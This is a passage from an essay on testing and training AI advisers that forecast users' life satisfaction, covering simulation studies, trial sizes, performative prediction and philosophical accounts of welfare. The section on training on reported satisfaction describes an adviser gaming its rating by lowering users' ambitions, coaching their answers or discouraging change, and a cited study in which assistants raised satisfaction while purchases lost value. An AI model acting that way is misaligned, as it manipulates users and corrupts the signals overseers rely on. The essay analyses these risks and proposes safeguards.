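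Powdthavee used the experiment to learn how the model produces its predictions, a legitimate purpose that does not require human answers. He cites a 2026 study by Li and Ji, which found only a weak link between how realistic a model's simulated data look and how accurately it estimates treatment effects in experiments. He also cites a more encouraging study, which found that language models can rank the effects of social science experiments even though they misjudge the sizes. An adviser that could reliably rank the engineer's options would be useful even if it misjudged the size of their effects. However, those experiments tested treatments on groups of people, and she needs a ranking for herself.

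### Simulating a named person

The profiles in these studies contain a few dozen facts. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much more in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and their views on society, and the participants also filled in long questionnaires. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads this material and answers other questions as that person would, taken from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

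| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and questionnaires | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A simulation given only a person's demographic traits was hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and questionnaires together closed about two thirds of the gap between that accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

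An earlier version of the study reported 85% accuracy for simulations based on interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers, not the percentage of answers predicted correctly. By that measure, the best simulation in the table scores 92%, while giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

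The extra material also improved predictions of personality, but not of how people played economic games for real money. In simulations of five published experiments, the models exaggerated how much the treatment changed people's answers, and the extra material removed only about half of the exaggeration. An adviser that made the same mistake would overstate how much the director's post would change the engineer's life, as people tend to do themselves.

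A separate test of such simulations, or "digital twins", had much weaker results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same language model without the personal details, and their answers reflected stereotypes. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for questions with ordered answers. Differences in the questions, models and correlation methods could all contribute to the gap, so an adviser's developers could not assume that the higher figure would hold for a new kind of question.

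Even a perfect simulation of the engineer as she is today might forecast her satisfaction poorly. Asked how satisfied she would be as a director, it should give the same answer she would. If she expects too much from the title or overlooks the budget meetings, its answer would contain the same errors. To improve on her forecast, an adviser has to depart from what she would say, and a test that rewards agreement with her answers would score that as a mistake.

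Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that tries to infer the motives behind what people do on their computers from a record of chats or screenshots. For example, it might infer that a student values learning but has taken on too much to make time for it. Users rated its conclusions as deeper than those of an earlier system but slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3). Such a system could help an adviser find out whether the engineer mainly wants the salary and the title, a kind of motive associated with overoptimism among home buyers. But users can only confirm that a motive sounds right to them, and the researchers did not test whether the inferred motives predicted later satisfaction.

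### Forecasting feelings after an event

There is very little direct evidence on how well language models forecast people's feelings after a real event. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) comes fairly close. Ten models rated feelings about gaining or losing money in two decision tasks. When the models judged each outcome in isolation, losses and gains had unequal effects on their ratings, but this difference was mostly absent from their choices. When the models could compare an outcome with other ratings, their ratings were much closer to linear in the amount of money. An adviser's forecast might therefore depend on whether the engineer asks about the director's post alone or together with her present job.

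The study also suggests that training models to give replies people like may make the models overrate how good a gain will feel. It describes the models' ratings as unreliable substitutes for human affective forecasts where they differ from the human pattern. The study did not track how people felt after winning or losing.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not test changes over time, and they note that neither regression nor language models can foresee a sudden bereavement or divorce. No published study appears to have recorded both a model's forecasts and people's own forecasts of their satisfaction when they faced a major decision, then compared both with their later satisfaction.

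Results from different studies don't show whether models forecast satisfaction better than people do, because the models had an easier task. An R² of 0.30 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between predicted and actual satisfaction, while people's forecasts of their feelings correlated with the outcome at only 0.28 on average. But the models estimated people's present satisfaction from a full survey, whereas the people predicted their reactions to events that had not happened yet.

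## How an adviser's welfare forecasts would be tested

A fair comparison would have people and an adviser predict the same ratings before anyone could know the outcome. Researchers could recruit people who face a large decision, such as whether to apply for a promotion, and take these steps:

1. Before deciding, each person rates her life from 0 to 10 and predicts her rating one, three and five years later, once for each option.
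2. The adviser makes the same predictions from what she has told it about herself, and the researchers store them where she cannot see them.
3. The researchers add a forecast that needs no AI, such as the average rating of people her age in a national survey.
4. On each date, they ask her the same question in the same words, whatever she chose.
5. They compare her new rating with all three forecasts for the option she took.

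A person whose forecast will be compared with the adviser's has to make hers before she sees the adviser's, or she may copy it. The researchers have to announce in advance which measure they will use and when they will take it, or they could pick the measure and dates that made the adviser look best.

A model will be replaced before a five-year test of it ends. Anderson and colleagues want companies to rerun their well-being evaluations after every major update, which is impossible if each evaluation takes five years. Researchers could instead keep the participants' original answers and have each new model forecast those participants' outcomes, as long as its training data contains nothing about them.

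### Skill and calibration

Skill measures how far an adviser improves on some other forecast, called the reference:

skill = 1 − (adviser's mean squared error ÷ reference's mean squared error)

A perfect adviser has a skill of 1, an adviser that only matches the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. R² is the special case in which the reference is the average rating. Here is an example with four people:

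| Person | Own forecast | Adviser's forecast | Simple average | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Chloe | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Dev | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Mean squared error | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | |

The adviser's skill is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71, against the people's own forecasts and 1 − 1/2, or 0.50, against the simple average. The people's forecasts were less accurate than the simple average, with a skill of −0.75 against it.

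The skill score of 0.71 overstates the adviser's advantage. These people predicted 1.5 points too high on average, and anyone who had learned of that bias from earlier participants could have subtracted 1.5 from each forecast. This would have cut the mean squared error of their forecasts to 1.25 and the adviser's skill against the corrected forecasts to 0.20. A test should therefore include people's own forecasts with the usual bias removed, since an adviser that can't beat those is no more useful than this simple correction.

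Forecasts are calibrated if the people who get a particular forecast match it on average. The adviser in the table is calibrated, because the two people with a forecast of 6 averaged 6 and the two with a forecast of 8 averaged 8. But predicting the simple average for everyone is calibrated too, even though it gives Ana and Dev the same forecast. If the adviser gives ranges, its 80% ranges should contain the later rating 80% of the time.

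As with R², noise in people's answers keeps even an excellent adviser's skill well below 1. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, cites correlations of only 0.5 to 0.7 between ratings the same people gave one day to two weeks apart. Researchers could roughly halve the squared error from this noise by asking each person twice, two weeks apart, and averaging the answers.

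### Why following people up is not enough

Suppose the adviser predicts that the engineer will rate her life 7.2 if she becomes a director and 7.6 if she stays in her present job. She becomes a director and, three years later, rates her life 7.2. The level forecast for the director job was right. But nobody can find out how she would have rated her life in her old job, so the effect forecast of −0.4 remains untested. An adviser that had predicted 7.2 for both jobs would have scored just as well.

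Tracking thousands of engineers doesn't solve this, because those who become directors differ from those who don't. Researchers cannot assign directors' posts at random, but they can randomise what people hear before they decide.

Researchers could give a random half of the participants access to the adviser, then compare the two halves' later satisfaction to see whether access helps. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) recommend much the same trial for models that predict patients' outcomes. Researchers would give randomly chosen carers access to the model and compare how their patients fared with how other carers' patients fared.

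This comparison measures the value of the whole service, so an adviser could pass by being a good listener even if its forecasts of how a change would affect people were worthless. To test the forecasts themselves, researchers can take people who are open to either choice and encourage a random half to make the change, as the coin-toss study did. Before anyone is assigned, the adviser would record who it expects to gain or lose from changing. If the forecasts are right, encouragement should raise later satisfaction among the predicted gainers and lower it among the predicted losers.

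Some participants would then get a push towards a choice that the adviser expects to make them less satisfied. That is hard to defend unless they are undecided, know that the push is random and can ignore it.

### How many people a trial needs

A standard approximation gives the size of each group:

people per group = 16 × variance ÷ effect²

To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.2 points on life satisfaction at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,900 people per group. This is 16 times the variance of the ratings (about 2.2², or 4.84), divided by the square of the effect (0.2², or 0.04).

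That assumes everyone does what the researchers assign. If encouragement changes only one decision in ten, the average difference between the groups shrinks from 0.2 points to 0.02. Because the formula squares this difference, the trial then needs a hundred times as many participants.

| Share of decisions that encouragement changes | Difference between groups | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 1,936 |
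| Half | 0.10 | 7,744 |
| A quarter | 0.05 | 30,976 |
| A tenth | 0.02 | 193,600 |

The bottom row is realistic, since the coin changed about one important decision in nine.

These figures are for detecting an average effect. Checking whether predicted gainers benefit more than predicted losers means comparing two effects, each estimated from half of the participants. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points between those effects takes four times as many people in total, about 15,500 if everyone follows the assignment and 1.5 million if one in ten does.

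Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for each person's rating at the start. If that rating has a correlation of 0.5 with the later one, the adjustment cuts the variance, and therefore the required number of participants, by a quarter. They could also limit the trial to choices that probably have large effects. Detecting an effect of 0.5 points takes only about 310 people per group if everyone complies.

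Few organisations other than the largest chatbot companies could recruit on this scale. Anthropic's sample of a million conversations contained nearly 10,000 about careers. At that rate, finding the 387,000 people in the table's bottom row would take about 39 million conversations, even if all of them were weighing a suitable decision and agreed to take part.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

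If the engineer hears that she will be miserable as a director, she may start the job expecting to be miserable and become so as a result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term performative prediction for forecasts that can change what they predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false.

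In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can account for their own influence and still come true. Suppose people who hear a forecast of *p* end up rating their lives 3 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 8 leads to a rating of 7, and a forecast of 4 leads to a rating of 5, but a forecast of 6 comes true. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), such a forecast exists whenever the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps.

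Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, but that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose new directors who hear that they have an even chance of liking the job never quite commit to it, and half of them like it. Those who hear that they will certainly like it throw themselves into the work and do like it. Those who hear that they will certainly hate it hold back and hate it. All three forecasts are calibrated, but the even-odds forecast doesn't help predict which directors will be satisfied. The other two are always correct, so they would score equally on a test of accuracy, although one leads every director to like the job and the other leads every director to hate it.

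Van Amsterdam's team describes a medical version. A cancer centre predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good forecast. Fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help most. These patients die sooner, as predicted, and the model still distinguishes longer from shorter survivors at least as well as before.

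Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a simple case in which doctors treated everyone or no one before they had a model. They prove that if the model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, it has made no difference to patients. Either the doctors treat the same people as before, or they have changed the treatment only where it has no effect. Developers should therefore not take an adviser's unchanged calibration as proof that it helps. If a warning about long evenings leads the engineer to negotiate shorter hours, the forecast of low satisfaction turns out wrong because the warning helped.

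Researchers can separate an adviser's accuracy from its influence by having it forecast everyone's satisfaction and showing a random half of the people their forecasts. The forecasts that people don't see measure how well the adviser predicts. If the forecasts that people do see turn out to be more accurate, seeing them probably moved people's satisfaction toward the predicted level. The difference in average satisfaction between the two halves shows whether seeing a forecast made people more satisfied.

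There is some evidence that a personal forecast changes how people feel. Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, gave 76 people fake DNA results and then put them through a stressful mock job interview. Those told they were genetically prone to stress reported more restlessness than the others, both before and after the interview. The groups did not differ significantly in heart rate, blood pressure or stress hormones. Life satisfaction and experienced affect are also self-reported, so telling the engineer her forecast might change her rating without changing much else in her life.

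Forecasts seem to have less influence on what people do. In *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, a trial with 569 British adults, people who learned their risk of diabetes were no more active eight weeks later than people who got only standard advice. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* pooled six studies with 1,704 people and also found no effect on physical activity. But starting to exercise is harder than declining to apply for a job, so an adviser's forecast might influence a career decision more.

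### When people use the scale differently

A rating of 7 may not mean the same thing to the engineer in three years as it does now. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rates a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and rates the same chronic pain at 5. Fabian calls this kind of change scale norming. If it happens between a forecast and its follow-up, the forecast can look wrong even if the person knew exactly how she would feel.

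Fabian illustrates the problem with a lottery for visas that let Tongans move to New Zealand. The winners earned more than the losers but placed themselves no higher on a ten-step ladder from poor to rich. However, they placed their former lives in Tonga 0.75 steps below their present ones. A researcher who saw only the ratings of their present lives would have concluded that moving made no difference to how well off they felt.

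Fabian also asked 1,328 people to draw a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years, and to rate their lives now and ten years ago. For 13.6% of them, the line and the ratings disagreed in a way that suggests their rating scale had changed. One person drew a line that rose by nine steps but gave the same rating for both dates. Poor memory does not easily explain the mismatch, because it should affect both kinds of answer alike, but carelessness might.

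Odermatt and Stutzer looked for the same problem in the German panel by comparing people's original ratings of a year with their later ratings of that year. They found no systematic difference after widowhood or unemployment, so a changing scale probably does not explain why people underestimated their recovery. The test did not work for marriage or disability.

Random assignment cancels out changes in scale use that affect both groups equally, such as those due to age, but not changes caused by the choice itself. For example, the engineer might use the scale differently if she starts comparing herself with other directors. To correct for this, researchers could add questions that have the same objective answer for everyone, such as how dark a shade of grey is, as proposed in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023). If directors'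 answers to those questions drift, researchers can adjust their life satisfaction ratings to match. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 people. A simpler safeguard is to also ask participants whether their lives are better or worse than when the study began.

The steps on the scale may also be unequal, so that going from 7 to 8 is a bigger improvement than going from 5 to 6. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers to see how much this matters. Mildly unequal steps rarely changed whether something appeared to raise or lower well-being, but they made comparisons of effect sizes unreliable. A trial could therefore give stronger evidence about whether the director's post raises satisfaction than about how much extra pay makes up for an extra hour at work.

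### Rationalising and dropping out

People tend to defend choices they made large sacrifices for. Fabian describes an ambitious lawyer who finally becomes a partner, finds the job disappointing and persuades herself that it is excellent. If the engineer does the same, her high rating will make a correct warning look mistaken.

Random assignment cancels this effect if people rationalise both options equally, but they probably defend a hard-won promotion more than a job they already had. The researchers should therefore ask about life as a whole before they mention the decision. They should also measure experienced affect by asking people how they feel at random moments, which leaves less opportunity to justify a career. Answers about regret are the most prone to rationalisation, because people have to judge the choice itself.

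Fabian cautions that researchers should prove this kind of bias, not assume it, since the question is meant to elicit the person's own view. On the life-satisfaction account of welfare, a director who has talked herself into loving her job may really be better off.

Dropout can distort a test more than rationalising does. Of the 358 Germans in Odermatt and Stutzer's study who lost their jobs in plant closures, only 210 stayed in the survey for at least five years. Suppose an adviser predicts an average of 7.0 for a group, and the 60% who answer the follow-up average 7.2. The forecast looks slightly too pessimistic, but if the other 40% would have averaged 6.0, the whole group's average is about 6.7 (0.6 × 7.2 + 0.4 × 6.0) and the forecast was too optimistic.

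Researchers can pay people to answer. They can also try hard to reach a random sample of those who don't, and use that sample's ratings to estimate the ratings of the rest. They should also check whether dropout differs between the groups in a trial, since people who followed the adviser and regretted it may stop answering its messages. A trial that lost people as fast as the German survey did would have to start with about 3,300 people per group to finish with 1,900.

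### The choice of date

A forecast of life satisfaction that is accurate for one year after an event can be badly wrong for another. The table shows how far Germans' life satisfaction was from its baseline in each year after an event, and what they predicted in the first year for five years ahead.

| | Widowhood | Job loss after a plant closure | Marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for five years ahead | −0.617 | −0.630 | +0.202 |
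| Actual, first year | −1.241 | −1.083 | +0.345 |
| 1–2 years | −0.481 | −0.635 | +0.153 |
| 2–3 years | −0.201 | −0.521 | +0.100 |
| 3–4 years | −0.025 | −0.241 | +0.128 |
| 4–5 years | +0.037 | −0.182 | +0.145 |
| 5–6 years | +0.017 | −0.136 | +0.069 |

People who lost their jobs in a plant closure made a forecast that almost exactly matched how they felt in the second year, but the forecast was for a different year. Newlyweds' overestimate is 0.13 points if researchers check it after five to six years and 0.06 a year earlier. A company that could choose the date afterwards could therefore make the same adviser look good or bad at forecasting.

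The remedy is to have everyone forecast satisfaction on several dates and to publish the scores for every date. The follow-ups should also all fall in the same month because, as Fabian points out, someone may think mainly of her business at the end of the financial year and of her family at Christmas.

### Training on reported satisfaction

A company that collects later ratings could also train its adviser to raise them. That would fix one fault of training on immediate approval, because the adviser would no longer gain by making a bad choice sound good. Liang and colleagues trained an assistant on immediate ratings in simulated shopping conversations. Customers' satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The researchers found a similar conflict when they trained assistants to recommend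 restaurants and university courses.

Unlike a television's resolution, life satisfaction cannot be checked independently, because the rating is itself the target. An adviser could raise the rating by helping the engineer find work she enjoys. It could also persuade her to want less, so that her present life compares well with her hopes. Or it could coach her answers, for instance by reminding her just before a follow-up of everything going well.

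The timing of the follow-up could push the adviser towards lowering people's ambitions. In the earlier example, applying for the director's post slightly raises the engineer's expected satisfaction in the long run. But if the company asks for her rating a month after the decision, when a rejection still hurts badly, applying may lower her expected rating. Training would then teach the adviser to discourage people like her from applying.

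If an adviser were instead rewarded for accurate forecasts, it could improve its score by talking the engineer out of any change, because her satisfaction is easier to predict if she stays in a job she has had for years.

Developers can guard against these shortcuts by judging the adviser on outcomes they never use in training. An independent group could measure a user's experienced affect, ask her friends how she seems, and record whether she still pursues goals she cared about before she started using the adviser. If the rating used in training rises but these measures don't, the adviser has probably learned to raise the rating without improving lives. Anderson's group also wants developers to set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, rather than rely on a single score to discourage them.

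### Delayed outcomes and their privacy costs

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies ask willing users about outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate their models, and would train on the answers only after checking that they measure what they should. The proposal describes several ways to turn these outcomes into training signals, and their costs differ widely.

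The easiest training method is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. This requires no follow-up with users, but someone has to show that the features lead to better outcomes. A company could also train a second model to predict outcomes from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as rewards. That model would be a welfare forecaster too, so it would need the tests described above before anyone relied on it. The method that takes the most work is to collect real outcomes and train the adviser to prefer whole conversations that led to less regret.

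Real outcomes are a weak signal even when they are available. If one style of career advice leaves people 0.2 points more satisfied than another, a company needs about 3,900 follow-up ratings to detect the difference. A follow-up after a few weeks is also too early for the engineer, who may not have heard back about the job by then. Training an adviser on regret might also teach it to favour caution, because someone who never applied can't know what she missed.

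Anderson's group takes seriously the privacy objection that these tests would give companies a reason to monitor people's lives. To link advice to its results, a company has to record who asked about leaving a marriage or a job, and then contact that person again, perhaps for years. The group replies that companies already train on signals such as engagement, which can also affect people's lives without anyone checking how. It recommends collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in.

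Testing an adviser takes much less data than training one. To score its forecasts, researchers need only those forecasts, the person's choice, the dates and the later ratings, so they can delete the conversation. Training on outcomes requires the conversation, because the model has to learn which replies led to which results.

Opting in could also give people a say in what the adviser aims for. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that users and communities should decide which goals a system pursues on their behalf. The engineer might accept training that rewards progress on her own projects but refuse training that rewards her life satisfaction. However, people who agree to years of questions probably differ from those who refuse, so an adviser trained on volunteers' answers would learn mainly what satisfies volunteers.

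## Whether predicted dissatisfaction is a reason to change a goal

Suppose an adviser has passed such tests and predicts that the engineer would rate her life 0.2 points lower with the director's post than without it. She expects the post to raise her rating by 0.6 points. A short argument leads from her mistake to the conclusion that she should drop the goal:

1. She overestimates how satisfied the post would make her.
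2. The adviser's forecast is better than hers, and it favours life without the post.
3. Her welfare depends only on how satisfied she is with her life.
4. Her welfare should decide which goals she pursues.
5. So she should give up the post.

The argument works only if the forecast is that she would be more satisfied without the post, not just that she overestimates how satisfied it would make her. The German home buyers who moved in order to own overestimated their future satisfaction, but they still ended up slightly above their baseline, so a perfect forecast would have given them no reason to keep renting. If she accepts the forecast that she would be more satisfied without the post, whether she should change her goal depends on whether satisfaction is all there is to her welfare, and on whether she should care only about her welfare.

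### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being in love. In his 1989 version, a person plugs in for life and forgets having done so. Everything feels real, and nobody outside needs her help, because everyone else can plug in too. If her welfare depended only on her experiences, she would be better off in the machine. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites one study in which 84% said this and another, with a shorter description of the machine, in which 71% did.

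Philosophers usually use the example against hedonism, but it also threatens the claim that welfare is life satisfaction. Someone in the machine might believe she was a celebrated poet and rate her life 10. If her life is not going well, a high rating cannot be sufficient for welfare. The philosopher L. W. Sumner avoids this result by counting people's satisfaction only if they are well informed about their lives and judge them by values that are their own. The 10 does not count by that standard, and a director's 8 would not count either if it depended on her not knowing that her staff despised her. An adviser that predicts ratings would predict the 8 whether or not it depended on her ignorance.

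But people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the best explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine already being in a machine they could leave. In one version, where their real life was in a prison, only 13% chose to leave. Weijers tried to weaken the bias by asking people what a stranger should do if he had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. A small majority, 55%, chose the machine for him.

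About a third of those who refused to use the experience machine in Weijers's study ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a moral reason to refuse and is not evidence about their own welfare.

Newer versions of the experience machine thought experiment don't involve choosing whether to leave one's current life. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and a second man with exactly the same experiences whose family and colleagues are deceiving him for their own gain. Most people find the first life better, and status quo bias can't explain that. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object to a similar comparison, arguing that the real life also does some good for the world, so people may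 be judging which life is morally better instead of which is better for the person living it.

The thought experiment is therefore weaker evidence than philosophers once assumed, but 45% of Weijers's participants still chose reality for the stranger. The experiment only has to show that real achievement adds something to welfare. If it does, the engineer could be better off as a director despite rating her life 0.2 points lower. Nobody knows how many points of satisfaction an achievement is worth, so the forecast isn't enough to determine whether she would be better off.

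### Contentment with very little

People can also be satisfied because they have stopped hoping for more. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people in long-term poverty or oppression often learn to enjoy small things and to want only what seems possible, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows said so, though they were an especially deprived group.

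In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if it changes because an option is out of reach, without the person noticing why, as when the fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster contrasts this with learning, and the difference can show when the option becomes available. Suppose two women who prefer their village are each offered a flat in the city. The one who has tried city life will probably still prefer the village, but the one who prefers it only because she could never leave may change her mind.

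A satisfaction forecast does not capture this distinction. Suppose the engineer's firm has never promoted a woman, she gave up on promotion years ago, and she rates her life 7.6. An adviser might correctly predict that she will be just as satisfied if she never applies. But the prediction is correct partly because she has adapted to being shut out. An adviser that considered only satisfaction would have little reason to suggest better prospects to people who had learned to live without them.

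A preference can be adaptive without being mistaken. Dialysis patients rate their quality of life higher than healthy people expect. They have adapted, but they also know much more about life on dialysis. An adviser that discounted their ratings would replace their judgment with that of people who know less. Similarly, an engineer who likes her job does not have to prove that she would still like it if she could easily become a director.

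### Choosing the less happy option

Even if welfare consisted only of satisfaction, people might care more about other goals. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 Americans about hypothetical choices between two options. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults surveyed by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University. In the scenario closest to the engineer's decision, the choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six hours of sleep.

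Most participants named both the option they would choose and the option they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. Both answers rest on the same beliefs about the future, so a mistaken forecast can't explain a difference between them. For example, someone who overestimates how happy a higher salary will make her should name the better-paid job both times.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time. The table shows how often students chose an option even though they expected the other one to make them happier. It leaves out those who expected no difference in happiness.

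| First option / second option | Chose first, expected second to be happier | Chose second, expected first to be happier |
|---|---|---|
| More pay / more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| Boring internship that helps career / interesting one that doesn't | 35% | 3% |
| Selective, isolated college / sociable, less selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Better-paid painting / fame after death | 17% | 8% |
| Apple / orange | 2% | 3% |

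Far more people gave up happiness for pay or a career than the other way round. If people had answered carelessly, the two columns would probably be similar, as they are for the apple and the orange. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than expected it to make them happier.

The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of their choices. Each extra point of expected happiness on a seven-point scale went with an increase of 0.46 points on a six-point scale of choice. The next strongest predictors were a sense of purpose (0.12), control over one's life (0.08), the happiness of one's family (0.08) and social status (0.06). The other aspects mattered more in some important decisions. In the choice between internships, expected happiness alone explained 24% of the variation,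 and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any such reversals, only 7% called them mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Asking the same people both questions may have exaggerated the conflict. The share favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each.

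Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so the same four economists also studied a real one. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. A national system uses these rankings to assign the places and gives students good reason to rank honestly. The students rated what their lives would be like in each of their top four programmes. When they expected to be more satisfied with their lives in one programme than in another, they had ranked that programme higher in 77% of cases. The figure was 71% for expected happiness on a typical day. Both figures may be too high, because students who have just made a choice tend to speak well of it.

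Prestige and a partner's wishes counted for much more in the students' rankings than in their forecasts of their own happiness. The students may have accepted a few miserable years of training in return for a happier career, but expected happiness over a lifetime did not fully explain their choices either. They also predicted their happiness for their first ten years as doctors, the rest of their careers and their retirement. An index that combined these forecasts with happiness during training matched their rankings in only 69% of the cases in which it favoured one programme.

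Some psychologists regard choices like these as errors. Christopher Hsee and colleagues argue that people give too much weight to things that are easy to count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. That could explain why the reversals tend to favour money. The explanation is less convincing for the students who were trying to please a partner, or for those who said they had put their family's happiness before their own. A survey can't show which factors people ought to consider. But if an adviser made the same forecasts as these people and always recommended the happier option, it would contradict about one in six of their choices, and few of them would agree that they had made a mistake.

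People also differ in how much happiness they want. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of people in a cross-cultural study preferred the idea of being happy to being unhappy, but their ideal level of happiness varied between cultures and was highest in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ones. An adviser that always aimed for the highest possible rating would follow an ideal that many of its users don't share.

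A person may already expect the lower satisfaction that an adviser forecasts. A couple may want a child while expecting years of broken sleep and no gain in satisfaction. An artist may choose a style that will make her famous only after her death over one that sells better now. In the painting scenario, 8% of the students made this choice despite expecting the better-paid style to make them happier. An activist may expect her campaign to make her tired and anxious, and run it anyway because she thinks a prison should close. None of these people has made a forecasting error for the adviser to correct.

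The artist might say that leaving a mark on the history of art makes her life go better for her, and so deny that welfare is only satisfaction. The activist can accept that the campaign is bad for her and still deny that her own welfare should decide what she does. The engineer would be in the activist's position if she wanted the director's salary to pay for her parent's care. Her welfare would still be a reason to consider, but other reasons could outweigh it.

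### What a fully informed person would want

Even if a satisfaction forecast can't decide the matter, it may help show what the engineer would want if she knew more. In a well-known 1986 account of this kind, Peter Railton holds that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water or another clear drink.

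Railton asks what a person's informed self would want for their actual self because the two are in different circumstances. An engineer who knew everything about directors' lives would have no reason to ask a director about them, but she would want her actual self to ask.

The forecast then becomes one of the facts that the informed engineer knows. She knows that the post would lower her satisfaction by 0.2 points, how much it would help her parent, and how interesting she would find the work. If she would still want her actual self to pursue the post, on Railton's account the post is good for her despite the forecast.

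*The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions whether desire-based accounts of well-being adequately explain why plugging into the machine would be bad for someone. They seem to, since most people want real lives. One difficulty is that some people would like to plug in, and a simple desire-based account implies that they would be better off if they did.

In a well-known objection to informed-desire accounts, David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know what all her possible lives would be like from the inside. Part of living an Amish life may be never having known the alternatives, in which case someone who remembers being a film star couldn't experience it in the same way. She could forget each life before starting the next and get all her memories back at the end, but she might still be unable to compare the lives from a single, stable point of view.

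Connie Rosati (1995) adds that so much knowledge might turn the engineer into a different person. If the informed version had different concerns and a different character, the actual engineer could reasonably ask why that person's opinion should determine what is good for her.

David Velleman (1988) criticised a similar theory by Richard Brandt, pointing out that the same facts can be presented in different ways and that people's desires may depend on the presentation. An adviser could tell the engineer that directors rate their lives 0.2 points lower than they otherwise would. It could also describe a director who eats dinner at her desk, or one who has just saved her team's project. All three descriptions could be accurate and still leave her wanting different things. An adviser therefore can't simply claim that she would give up the goal "if she were informed", because her reaction depends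 partly on how the adviser informs her.

These objections make it hard to define a person's good as whatever she would want if she knew everything, but a particular fact can still give her a reason to reconsider a goal. Lonnie can see why he shouldn't drink the milk without knowing what every possible life is like. Likewise, if the engineer wants the post because of one false belief about it, she has a reason to think again once she learns the truth, even if nobody can say what she would want if she knew everything.

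### Experiences that change what a person values

Some choices may be too unfamiliar to forecast and may also change the person who makes them. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) uses the example of deciding whether to have a first child. People are supposed to imagine what having a child would be like for them and compare it with remaining childless. To choose rationally this way, they need at least a rough idea of how good or bad each outcome would be.

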